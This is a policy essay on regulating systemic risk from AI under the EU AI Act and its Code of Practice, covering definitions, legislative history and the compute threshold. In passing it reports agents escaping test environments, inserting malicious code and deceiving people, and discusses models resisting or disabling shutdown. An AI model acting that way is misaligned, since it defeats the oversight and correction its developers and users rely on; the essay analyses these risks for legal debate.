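# Should the law regulate "systemic risk" from AI, and should philosophical argument about AI risk shape legislation?

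## What is "systemic risk" from AI, and what is in dispute?

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) defines systemic risk as a large-scale risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models and can spread across the economy or society. Examples include help with making biological weapons, attacks on computer networks, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The Act requires companies that develop such models to assess and reduce these risks. The rest of the Act follows the pattern of product-safety legislation, which sets rules that a product such as a toaster must meet before and while it is on sale.

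People disagree about whether the law should regulate systemic risk from AI. Critics consider many of these risks speculative and want legal duties to rest on demonstrated harms. Defenders reply that some harms would be too large or too hard to reverse for a legislature to wait until they are demonstrated, and that events in 2026 have made several of the risks concrete. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because "systemic" and "speculative" each have several meanings.

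### General-purpose models and product safety

A general-purpose AI model can perform many distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral as examples. These are large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous quantities of text and can then write text or computer code. One model can draft a contract, find a bug in a program and answer a chemistry question, and its developer need not choose among these uses in advance. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the model from the AI system, which is the finished product around it. ChatGPT is a system, with a chat window and a search tool, while the GPT model inside it also runs in other firms' products. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks of many steps with little supervision.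 According to guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive, an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system.

Product-safety law starts from what a product is for. A toaster is for browning bread, but its maker must also plan for predictable misuse, such as digging out a stuck slice with a knife. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which sets the default rules for consumer goods, a safe product presents no risk, or only a minimal and acceptable one, under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. Before the first sale, the manufacturer must analyse the risks and write technical documentation, then keep it for ten years in case the authorities ask for it. Household electrical appliances are also covered by the European Union's Low Voltage Directive, which leaves the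 checking entirely to the manufacturer, on the ground that nobody else knows the design and production process so well. For more dangerous goods, including many medical devices, an outside body must approve the product before it is sold.

These rules require a risk analysis before a product is sold, whether or not anyone has been injured. The general regulation also requires authorities to take account of the precautionary principle, which says they may act against a serious risk before scientists have established how large it is. But a toaster's hazards are shock, fire and burns, which engineers have measured for a century.

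The AI Act borrows much of this vocabulary. *Article 3* defines "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in terms that could also apply to a kitchen appliance. The Act sorts many AI systems by their use, so software for screening job applicants carries heavier duties than a spam filter. A general-purpose model has no single use, so the Act regulates these models by what they can do. Models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models have what the Act calls "high-impact capabilities", and the duties on systemic risk concern these models.

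### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

The best-established meaning of "systemic risk" comes from finance. Suppose a bank fails and cannot repay what it borrowed from other banks. Those banks take losses, and frightened depositors elsewhere withdraw their money. Banks that need cash all sell assets in the same week, so prices fall, which weakens institutions that never dealt with the first bank. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the idea from studies of the bank runs of the 1930s to the crisis of 2008. It quotes Kaufman and Scott's much-cited definition of systemic risk as the probability of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". Systemic risk in this sense depends on the links between institutions, and the bank that starts the cascade may be ordinary.

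The EU's Digital Services Act (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022), which covers online platforms and search engines, uses the term "systemic risk" without defining it. Article 34 requires the largest services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess at least once a year the systemic risks that stem from their design, functioning or use. It lists the kinds of risk they must assess, which Hacker and colleagues summarise as the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, threats to elections and public debate, and harm to minors and public well-being.

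ChatGPT has now crossed that line. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that it was classing the chatbot as a very large online search engine, which gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of EU users of its search function at 159.1 million.

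The AI Act shifts the emphasis to capability. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The full legal definition adds conditions about the kind of effect and how it spreads. *Recital 110*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, gives examples. They include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, models that copy themselves or train other models, "unintended issues of control", bias, disinformation and loss of privacy. Biased software and false information online have a long record of harm, but nobody has seen a model take part in a nuclear attack. The Act's systemic risks are therefore speculative in some cases but not in others. The Code of Practice, a voluntary EU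 code of 2025 that developers can follow to show that they meet their duties, singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

The same event can be systemic under one meaning and not under another. If a hundred lenders relied on similar, mediocre models and all cut off credit in the same week because the models shared a flaw, a financial regulator would consider this systemic. It is doubtful that it would count as systemic under the AI Act, because the flaw is not specific to the most advanced models. If one very advanced model gave a small group the missing steps for making a pathogen, that would clearly fall under the AI Act, though no chain of institutions had failed. Hacker and colleagues distinguish the two EU laws by the direction in which harm spreads. Under the Digital Services Act it spreads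 horizontally, from user to user, and under the AI Act it spreads vertically, from a model down into the products that contain it. OpenAI can have duties under both laws, under the first for ChatGPT's search function and under the second for its most capable models.

### Two questions that the debate runs together

Someone who asks whether the law should regulate systemic risk from AI may be asking either of two questions. One is whether large-scale AI risks should carry legal obligations at all. The other is what part philosophical or speculative reasoning should play in writing those obligations. Philosophical argument about AI risk means reasoning from concepts, thought experiments and values about what advanced AI might do and how much it would matter. The two questions are easy to confuse because loss of control is among the gravest of the listed risks, and people have long discussed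 it through thought experiments. But an answer to one does not settle the other, as four imaginary people can show.

A member of parliament reads the argument that a capable AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. She is convinced and votes for a legal duty to test models for such behaviour, although it has not yet hurt anyone. She favours legal duties and lets philosophical argument help shape them.

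The head of computer security at a hospital also wants the law to impose duties on AI developers. He has seen what criminals do with stolen passwords, and he wants developers to measure how well their models can break into networks before anyone else finds out. He would base the rule on incident reports and test results, and leave thought experiments about machines' goals to academic seminars.

A political philosopher believes that legislators should take philosophical arguments about the distant future seriously, including arguments about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. But she opposes the regulatory duties because she thinks a state strong enough to police all AI development would be a worse long-term danger than the models.

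The founder of a software company opposes both regulating systemic risk from AI and letting philosophical argument shape legislation. He thinks that courts can compensate people a product has injured, and that regulators and philosophers have nothing useful to add until someone is injured.

Public statements rarely make clear which question they answer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, includes two examples reported by POLITICO. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, defended enforcement of the EU's rules and pointed to cases in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived people. This argument for legal duties doesn't require a thought experiment. US President Donald Trump has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax", but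 that addresses only one class of risk. Someone could agree with him about extinction and still want developers to test their models for hacking ability.

Whether philosophical argument should shape legislation also has no simple yes-or-no answer, because every law about risk involves some philosophy. Even the rules for consumer goods refer to risks "considered acceptable", and no instrument measures acceptability. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. To compare the severity of misleading a million voters with that of injuring ten people, a lawmaker needs a view about what matters. Philosophical argument isn't always speculative, either. For example, people can ask whether a biased lending program wrongs those it turns down, which is a philosophical question about something that already happens. Forecasting AI's hacking ability next year from this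 year's test scores is speculative but not philosophical.

### Four senses of "speculative"

Calling a risk speculative usually means that people infer it from arguments, scenarios or extrapolation, with no record of the harm having occurred. In debates about AI, people also use "speculative" to make three other complaints, and answering each would take different evidence.

Experts can understand a danger well even if nobody has observed the harm, which is the usual complaint about systemic risk from AI. Engineers could describe how the core of a nuclear reactor would melt long before the accident at Chernobyl. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) applies to AI the sociologist Charles Perrow's remark that nuclear power had not yet been around long enough for its dangers to appear.

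Critics sometimes complain that nobody can describe the mechanism behind a systemic risk. When a model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, the steps to harm are few and familiar: an attacker exploits the flaw, the records become unreadable, and doctors postpone operations. Many people find it plausible that AI will erode democracy, but the steps from millions of private chatbot conversations to a weaker parliament are hard to set out and even harder to test.

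A harm can also have a clear mechanism but no reliable probability, which is a problem for a law that defines risk partly by probability. Suppose competent experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would kill ten million people anywhere between one in a hundred and one in a million. Multiplying probability by severity does not resolve their disagreement, because the expected toll is still 100,000 deaths a year on the high estimate and ten on the low one. The first figure would justify very expensive precautions, while the second is smaller than the toll of many household accidents.

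Finally, some harms depend on systems that do not exist yet. One example would be a model that designed its own successors faster than humans could supervise them. The dispute here is largely about whether such systems will arrive and how much warning there will be. The AI Act's definitions could cover them, because "the most advanced" models are whichever ones are most advanced at the time.

A risk can be speculative in one sense but not in another. No one has observed a deliberate epidemic that AI helped to cause, and its probability is unknown, but its mechanism is fairly easy to describe. An agent breaking out of a test environment has been observed, and may reveal a good deal about how such escapes happen, but it gives only weak grounds for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Carey calls the systemic risks of general-purpose models "speculative, diffuse, and embedded" in society,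 and contrasts them with the well-documented risks of finance. This criticism objects both that the risks have no record and that they have no clear mechanism, and a single incident might answer the first objection without answering the second.

### The main positions

The debate has more than two sides, and several of the positions below are compatible with one another.

- Some critics hold that legal duties should rest on demonstrated harms. Philosophers and scientists should go on debating the rest as the technology develops, and the law can follow when there is something to show.
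- Defenders of precaution hold that a legislature may act before the evidence is complete if the possible harm is very large or irreversible. They regard waiting as a decision with risks of its own.
- Others think that the charge of speculation is out of date. For them the incidents of 2026 have turned several of the feared risks, loss of control included, into matters of record.
- Hacker and colleagues support duties on systemic risk but consider the AI Act's version too narrow. They would also count large-scale discrimination and false output from AI, whether or not the model responsible is among the most advanced.
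- Carey considers regulation of general-purpose models essential and the concept of systemic risk a poor basis for it. In his account the phrase stands in for uncertainty about what the models will do, and leaves much of the decision about its content to the companies.
- Opponents of any special regime hold that the extreme dangers are imaginary, or that ordinary law can deal with whatever harm appears. They would leave developers under the same rules on liability, fraud and crime as everybody else.

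## Did philosophical argument put systemic risk into the AI Act?

Lawmakers reworked the AI Act mainly because companies had released products that did not fit its original design. Critics of the systemic-risk rules often assume that debate about hypothetical AI drove the EU to write them, which is only partly true. People who feared human extinction did add to the pressure, and some of their vocabulary reached the final text. Their concerns became more prominent in the Code of Practice, whose drafters kept loss of control on the list of risks that every signatory must assess and removed discrimination from it.

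### A law about uses

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about what people do with AI, which would ban a few uses and set strict rules for others. Kutterer (2024) recounts in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that the Commission expected no more than 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to fall under the strict rules. The Commission had in mind models that did one task, such as sorting images. A company that supplied a model for somebody else's product would only have to cooperate "as appropriate" with the product's maker.

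EU governments were arguing about general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT. They negotiate laws in the Council, which a different country chairs every six months. In November 2021, Slovenia, then the chair, proposed leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act. In 2022, France added a new title that extended some duties to general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses. The Council adopted a version of this on 6 December 2022, but it left the details for later and let developers avoid the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in their terms. This version still focused on particular uses and did not address systemic risk.

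OpenAI had released ChatGPT only days earlier. By January it had more than 100 million users, making it the fastest-growing consumer software up to then. A law organised by intended purpose was hard to apply to ChatGPT. The European Parliament was working more slowly than the Council and had not yet settled its position, so it could still respond.

### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause work for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so signers (Kahn 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). By mid-April there were more than 26,000, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the computer scientists behind modern AI, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers fear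 AI moving too fast, call for global oversight*. Business Recorder's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI systems* mentions the letter's warnings that AI could spread misinformation, already a familiar problem, at an unprecedented rate, and that machines could come to outnumber people, which was a hypothetical scenario.

Twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act, from five political groups ranging from the Greens to the national conservatives, replied on 17 April. In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*, Tudorache, Benifei and colleagues (2023) first explained that the arrival of powerful AI, the public's access to it and its rapid improvement over the past year had made them reflect on their work. They then turned to the pause letter, sharing some of its concerns, disagreeing with its "more alarmist statements"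 and accepting that the subject needed political attention. They promised to add rules for foundation models, the usual name at the time for what the Act now calls general-purpose models. Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation, calls summit on emerging tech* reported that Dragoş Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the Act with Brando Benifei, called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but also "another signal" that politicians should pay attention.

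This is the best evidence of why the lawmakers acted, because they wrote it while they were changing the law. It suggests that the products were their main reason and that the pause letter made the matter more urgent. Politicians do not always disclose their real reasons, and these twelve may have wanted to avoid being associated with talk of machines taking over. They were also under pressure from a separate group of prominent AI experts, who had asked the EU to widen the Act, as SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) noted.

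On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The twelve legislators had committed to rules on foundation models six weeks earlier, so the statement cannot be why they made that promise.

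Philosophical argument is also hard to find in the text that Parliament adopted on 14 June. The text would have required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and rights, the environment and democratic government. Developers would also have had to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove. Kutterer's account of these duties does not mention extinction or loss of control.

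The statement had a more visible effect on the Commission. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, read the statement out in her annual address to Parliament in September 2023. The Commission later guided the final negotiations over general-purpose models, though Kutterer noted in January 2024 that its proposals from that stage were not publicly available.

### The fight over tiers

That autumn Parliament, the Council and the Commission discussed putting light duties on all foundation models and heavier ones on the most capable. Google objected in an October paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. The company wanted binding rules for general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications, and a code of practice, written with industry, for the most advanced models. It complained, much as critics of the Act still do, that nobody had clearly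 defined the risk, so lawmakers could not draft proportionate requirements.

Google also criticized the plan to define the top tier by the amount of computation used to train a model. It pointed out that two models could use the same amount even if only one developer had checked its data for bias and tested for safety. It compared a good test of a model to a car crash test, which measures how the car performs and ignores how it was made. Google had an obvious commercial interest in these arguments, but its objection to using computation was fair. Kutterer also expected any such threshold to become less useful over time, because smaller models with better training data were already outperforming larger ones.

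In November France, Germany and Italy went further and proposed to leave foundation models to self-regulation. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, which are short descriptions of a model and its limits. The Future of Life Institute presumed that the three governments wanted to protect European companies such as Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, but the institute opposed the proposal, so its account of their motives may be biased.

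The Future of Life Institute's own reply, *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023), addressed misuse, bias and who should pay for safety. It argued that models could give people instructions for making malware, weapons and pathogens, that biased training data would affect every product built on a model, and that smaller firms could not repair a model's flaws from outside. It cited the European Digital SME Alliance, which had raised the last point on behalf of 45,000 businesses. Although the institute had published the pause letter, its reply did not argue that AI could cause human extinction. The institute may have judged that this argument would not persuade finance ministries.

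The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. It required every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model, and developers of models with systemic risk to also test for that risk and reduce it. Kutterer compares this structure to that of the Digital Services Act, which puts some duties on all online platforms and more on the largest. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, although Google had opposed a test based on computation. Google had also said that if lawmakers insisted on a top tier, they should define it by capability, aim it at new risks from new capabilities, and leave the details to voluntary codes. The Act looks much like that proposal, but the resemblance does not prove that Google brought it about.

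The threshold is one part of the Act that researchers concerned with existential risk influenced. Kutterer traces the idea of regulating by computation to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where philosophers studied existential risk. She also points to an influential July 2023 paper that suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations. Its lead author, Markus Anderljung, later became one of the experts who drafted the Code of Practice. But the threshold is based on the observation that models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, which is not an especially philosophical argument.

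Recital 110 shows the influence of philosophical argument more clearly. Its phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" also appears, word for word, in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU and 28 countries signed at a British summit on AI safety five weeks before the deal on the Act. Researchers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, and much of the early writing on it came from people worried about extinction. The recital's reference to models that copy themselves or train other models closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 governments had issued that October. Laura Caroli, in CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, writes that this code inspired the Act. So philosophical argument reached the law through diplomatic texts that governments had already approved.

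Recitals only help to interpret a law. The binding definition of systemic risk covers effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and does not single out control. Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, complains that the legislators borrowed the vocabulary of AI safety research without engaging with its central concepts, such as alignment, control and corrigibility (a system's readiness to let people correct it). The recital mentions control and alignment but explains neither, so most of her criticism stands.

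### How the Code's list changed

The Act became law in August 2024 and left much of the detail about systemic risk to the Code of Practice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, chose 13 independent experts to write it. Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. About 1,000 people attended the opening meeting that September. By Caroli's figures, academics and individual experts made up more than two-thirds of the participants and model developers only 4 per cent. But the developers also had separate workshops with the AI Office, and she expected the frankest exchanges there.

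| Version | Risks every signatory had to treat as systemic | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories may add others, such as major accidents and mass surveillance |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; loss of human oversight, now including automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Signatories must consider a separate list, including infrastructure failures and privacy |
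| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Discrimination joins the risks for "potential consideration" |
| Final Code, 10 July 2025 | The same four | Signatories must analyse whether other risks are systemic |

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) criticised the first draft's list of risks for giving too much room to remote hazards. The company, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, many of them from small developers, called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model". It also considered AI-assisted weapons a remote concern, though it was judging the models of 2024. It pointed out that automated AI research is not a harm in itself and at most makes other harms more likely. It thought only cyber offence and discrimination rested on specific accounts of how people would get hurt.

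Hugging Face thought the drafters had almost entirely missed the most likely danger, ordinary failure on a very large scale. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had crashed computers around the world. Hugging Face imagined a similar outage caused by faulty AI-written code in critical systems. It also worried about models that summarise people's histories so that an office can decide on their unemployment benefit. Companies could cause this kind of harm by deploying immature products everywhere at once, without any malicious user or runaway machine. This was also extrapolation, since AI had not caused the CrowdStrike outage, but it started from a real event.

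Hugging Face also offered a reasonable guess about why the drafters chose this list. The largest developers had already published safety frameworks on the same topics, so the drafters could expect them to agree to it. A week later, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) explained in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* how they had chosen the risks. They looked for harms that could spread quickly, cascade or prove irreversible. They also wanted risks that major international documents recognised, and that developers, scientists or others had already shown could be partly assessed. This last criterion gives Hugging Face's guess some support, because it favours risks that the large developers already measure.

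The same draft brought in the precautionary principle. The drafters also stopped listing automated AI research separately, which met one of Hugging Face's objections. They put infrastructure failures, the company's main worry, on the new list of additional risks, which signatories had to consider but did not have to treat as systemic.

Discrimination was still on the mandatory list of risks in the second draft and was removed only in the third, although Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, report criticism that the second draft had made it optional. Digital-rights groups objected to the third draft within days. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that Recital 110 names discrimination and privacy among its examples, yet neither was on the mandatory list. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which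 had taken part in the drafting, thought the text was moving further from the spirit of the Act. One explanation for the change was that risks to rights arise mainly in finished systems and so are the responsibility of the firms that build them. Civil-society groups disputed this, replying that the Act requires model developers to deal with every systemic risk, whatever duties other firms have.

Later in March, eight of the Act's negotiators wrote to Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, that they had never intended to make the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. They argued that the drafters had confused the capability test for which models the rules cover with the question of which risks those models pose. In their view, a company whose model met the test should also have to assess election interference and discrimination. Seven of the eight had also signed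 the April 2023 promise to regulate foundation models. The negotiators had a political interest in how people remembered the deal, and a letter written 15 months afterwards is weaker evidence than one from the time. But the letter is hard to reconcile with the idea that these legislators had set out to write a law about AI escaping human control.

Another objection was that the drafters had added duties that the Act did not contain. In Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), the legal scholar Martin Ebers argued that the Act requires developers to test their models but not to hire outside evaluators before release, which the third draft required. He had similar complaints about copyright and thought the whole procedure had too few legal safeguards. He argued that the Commission would exceed its powers if it approved the draft unchanged, because it may implement the Act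 but not amend it. His argument was about who may make law, and he did not object to listing loss of control or any other risk.

The final Code kept outside evaluation but exempted models that are as safe as ones already approved. Torchio and Goodger welcome the end of the optional tier, although four risks keep a special status, and they regret the removal of whistleblower protection. Benifei, in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, said that legislators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and that model developers had won important concessions. He and other members of Parliament also accused the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public transparency and to measures for assessing and reducing risk.

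### Weighing the causes

Product releases are the best-supported explanation, because people who disagree about nearly everything else accept it. The twelve legislators gave it as their reason in 2023, and Kutterer and Ebers later explained the rules in the same way. But ChatGPT's success explains only why lawmakers wanted rules for general-purpose models. They could have responded by extending the duties for high-risk uses, as the Council had begun to do in 2022. It is less certain why they created a category called systemic risk. Kutterer, who followed the negotiations closely, makes the informed guess that haste, the example of the Digital Services Act and the debate about existential risk "likely played a role" in how the Act connects risks with capabilities.

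There is more evidence of lobbying, but it is hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute got the binding duties on foundation models that it wanted, despite opposition from Google and three governments. According to Torchio and Goodger, US officials tried to influence the talks during the drafting of the Code, and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry had privileged access to the Commission in that period. This makes it plausible that companies helped to weaken the text, but it does not show that they had discrimination removed from the list. The drafters' own preference for risks that somebody already knew how to assess could also explain that removal.

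The influence of company frameworks is also difficult to separate from that of existential-risk advocacy. OpenAI and Anthropic published frameworks in 2023 for managing catastrophic risks from their models, and the heads of both companies had signed the extinction statement that May. If the drafters took their priorities partly from what companies already tested, some of the advocates' concerns reached the Code through the companies. Bengio could have brought those concerns in more directly, since he signed the pause letter and then helped to write the Code. But he was one of 13 authors, and public documents do not show who argued for which risk.

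The EU would probably still have regulated general-purpose models if nobody had published an open letter in 2023, because the Council had already started to do so. It would probably also have worried about cyberattacks and disinformation. Loss of control is the risk it would have been most likely to leave out of the law.

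## What do the EU's systemic-risk rules require?

The AI Act's duties on systemic risk apply before any harm has occurred, but the Act does not set an acceptable level of risk. Developers propose one themselves, and the European Commission judges whether they have done enough.

### The definition, clause by clause

Article 3(65) of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines systemic risk as a type of risk. Risk under the Act depends on severity as well as probability, so an unlikely harm can qualify if it would be severe enough.

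The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The standard for these capabilities rises whenever a better model comes out. The word "specific" probably excludes dangers that weaker models pose just as much, such as spam. Discrimination is a harder case, because Recital 110 gives harmful bias as an example of systemic risk, yet a mediocre model can be as biased as an excellent one. A strict reading of "specific" would therefore exclude bias despite the recital, which is roughly what the Act's negotiators and the drafters of the Code of Practice disagreed about. The recital also allows a compromise, because it describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities and reach. On that reading, a risk is specific to advanced models if they make it much worse.

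The risk must also come from a model, and the Act has no general definition of an AI model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) collects 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model". It proposes defining the model as only the trained parameters and their architecture. The boundary between model and system matters for agents because much of what an agent can do depends on the tools and passwords people give it.

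Next, the risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market". The EU passed the Act partly to improve its internal market, which helps explain why this condition applies even to a risk like an epidemic. A large epidemic would also disrupt trade. The impact can result from the models' reach, or from their harmful effects on fundamental rights, public health, security, safety or society in general.

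Those effects may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a risk can qualify even if the harm has never happened. How much speculative risk the law covers depends on this phrase. Limiting the law to demonstrated harms would require a different definition.

The Act does not define "reasonably foreseeable" by itself, but it defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A toaster maker who knows how people behave can foresee that some will stick a knife in the toaster. Likewise, a developer who knows that criminals buy stolen passwords can foresee that some of them will ask a capable model to help steal more. Both predictions are modest arguments from well-established premises.

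It is less clear whether "reasonably foreseeable" covers a risk known only from argument. The argument that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to avoid shutdown shows only that such resistance is conceivable. A reasonably foreseeable risk must be more than conceivable, or the word "reasonably" would exclude nothing. If a developer tests a model and finds that it sometimes disables the program meant to switch it off, the developer can then foresee that behaviour in the ordinary sense, even if no customer has suffered from it. The argument was the reason for running the test, but the result made the risk foreseeable. An argument could probably also make a risk foreseeable without a test if every premise had good support and the conclusion concerned models that companies were already selling or about to sell.

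A broader reading is possible. Recital 110 mentions unintended issues of control, so the legislators evidently thought them foreseeable enough to name. The Code is broader still. One of its recitals, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and signatories accept that they should extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. But neither a recital nor a voluntary code can enlarge the legal definition, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the phrase means.

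The last condition is that the risk "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the model's developer, through the companies that build products on it, to their customers. A security flaw in one popular model easily meets this condition, since it can appear in thousands of products on the same day. A model that escapes from its developer's computers fits the condition less well, because the escape need not involve any other company. The Act also exempts models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release.

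### Which models the rules cover

According to *Article 51* in the European Commission's edition, a model comes under the rules if suitable tests and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act uses a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in training as a shortcut. A floating-point operation is a simple calculation, such as multiplying two numbers.

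Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it processes in training. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to change the parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold of 10^25. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same number of tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

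The threshold is a total number of operations, though some articles mistakenly give it in operations per second. A group of computers performing 10^18 operations per second would take about 116 days to reach it, and a group ten times as fast would take about 12.

The rule of thumb can give too low a figure because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the total also includes computation for fine-tuning a model (training it further for particular tasks or behaviour) and generating artificial training data. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model used another 4 × 10^24 operations for these, the model would cross the threshold. Computation after release does not count, although a model can often solve harder problems when given more computing time for each one.

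Under Recital 111, training compute is only one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities, and the threshold should change as technology does. The Commission can amend the threshold without new legislation. The threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations in the official text of 27 July 2026.

Nobody outside the Commission and the companies knows exactly how many models are now above the threshold, because leading developers rarely disclose how much computation they use. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote in July 2025 that the threshold had covered a handful of models when the Act passed, and cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years.

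The experts had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies, so they worried that the computation threshold would eventually cover hundreds of models. Many of those models would be ordinary by then, but their developers would still face duties meant for the most advanced ones. The experts wanted the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than computation, and give developers a quick way to contest their classification.

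A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, or of it becoming clear that the model will, which may be long before training ends. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the developer argue, when it notifies, that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's guidelines require this argument to rest on the model's capabilities. A developer would have a good case if its enormous model turned out mediocre, but probably not if it pointed only to careful safeguards. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays under the rules.

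The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lists the factors the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and access to tools. The Commission must also consider the model's impact on the market, which the Act presumes is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but must give new reasons.

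### A risky model that may not be "general"

These rules apply only to general-purpose models, but a model can be dangerous without being general. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that designs proteins. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use such tools to design vaccines and treatments, but an attacker might use them to design a more dangerous pathogen.

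Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that they have not tested the ratings experimentally. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to increase real-world risk. The evidence that ESM3 is dangerous is therefore thin, but the legal gap would matter just as much for a more dangerous successor.

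To count as general-purpose under the Act, a model must show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act doesn't specify whether many tasks within biology are enough. One recital suggests that the protein model ESM3 qualifies, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general, and the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. The Commission's guidelines suggest that ESM3 doesn't qualify, because their indicative test is whether a model took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and ESM3 produces proteins.

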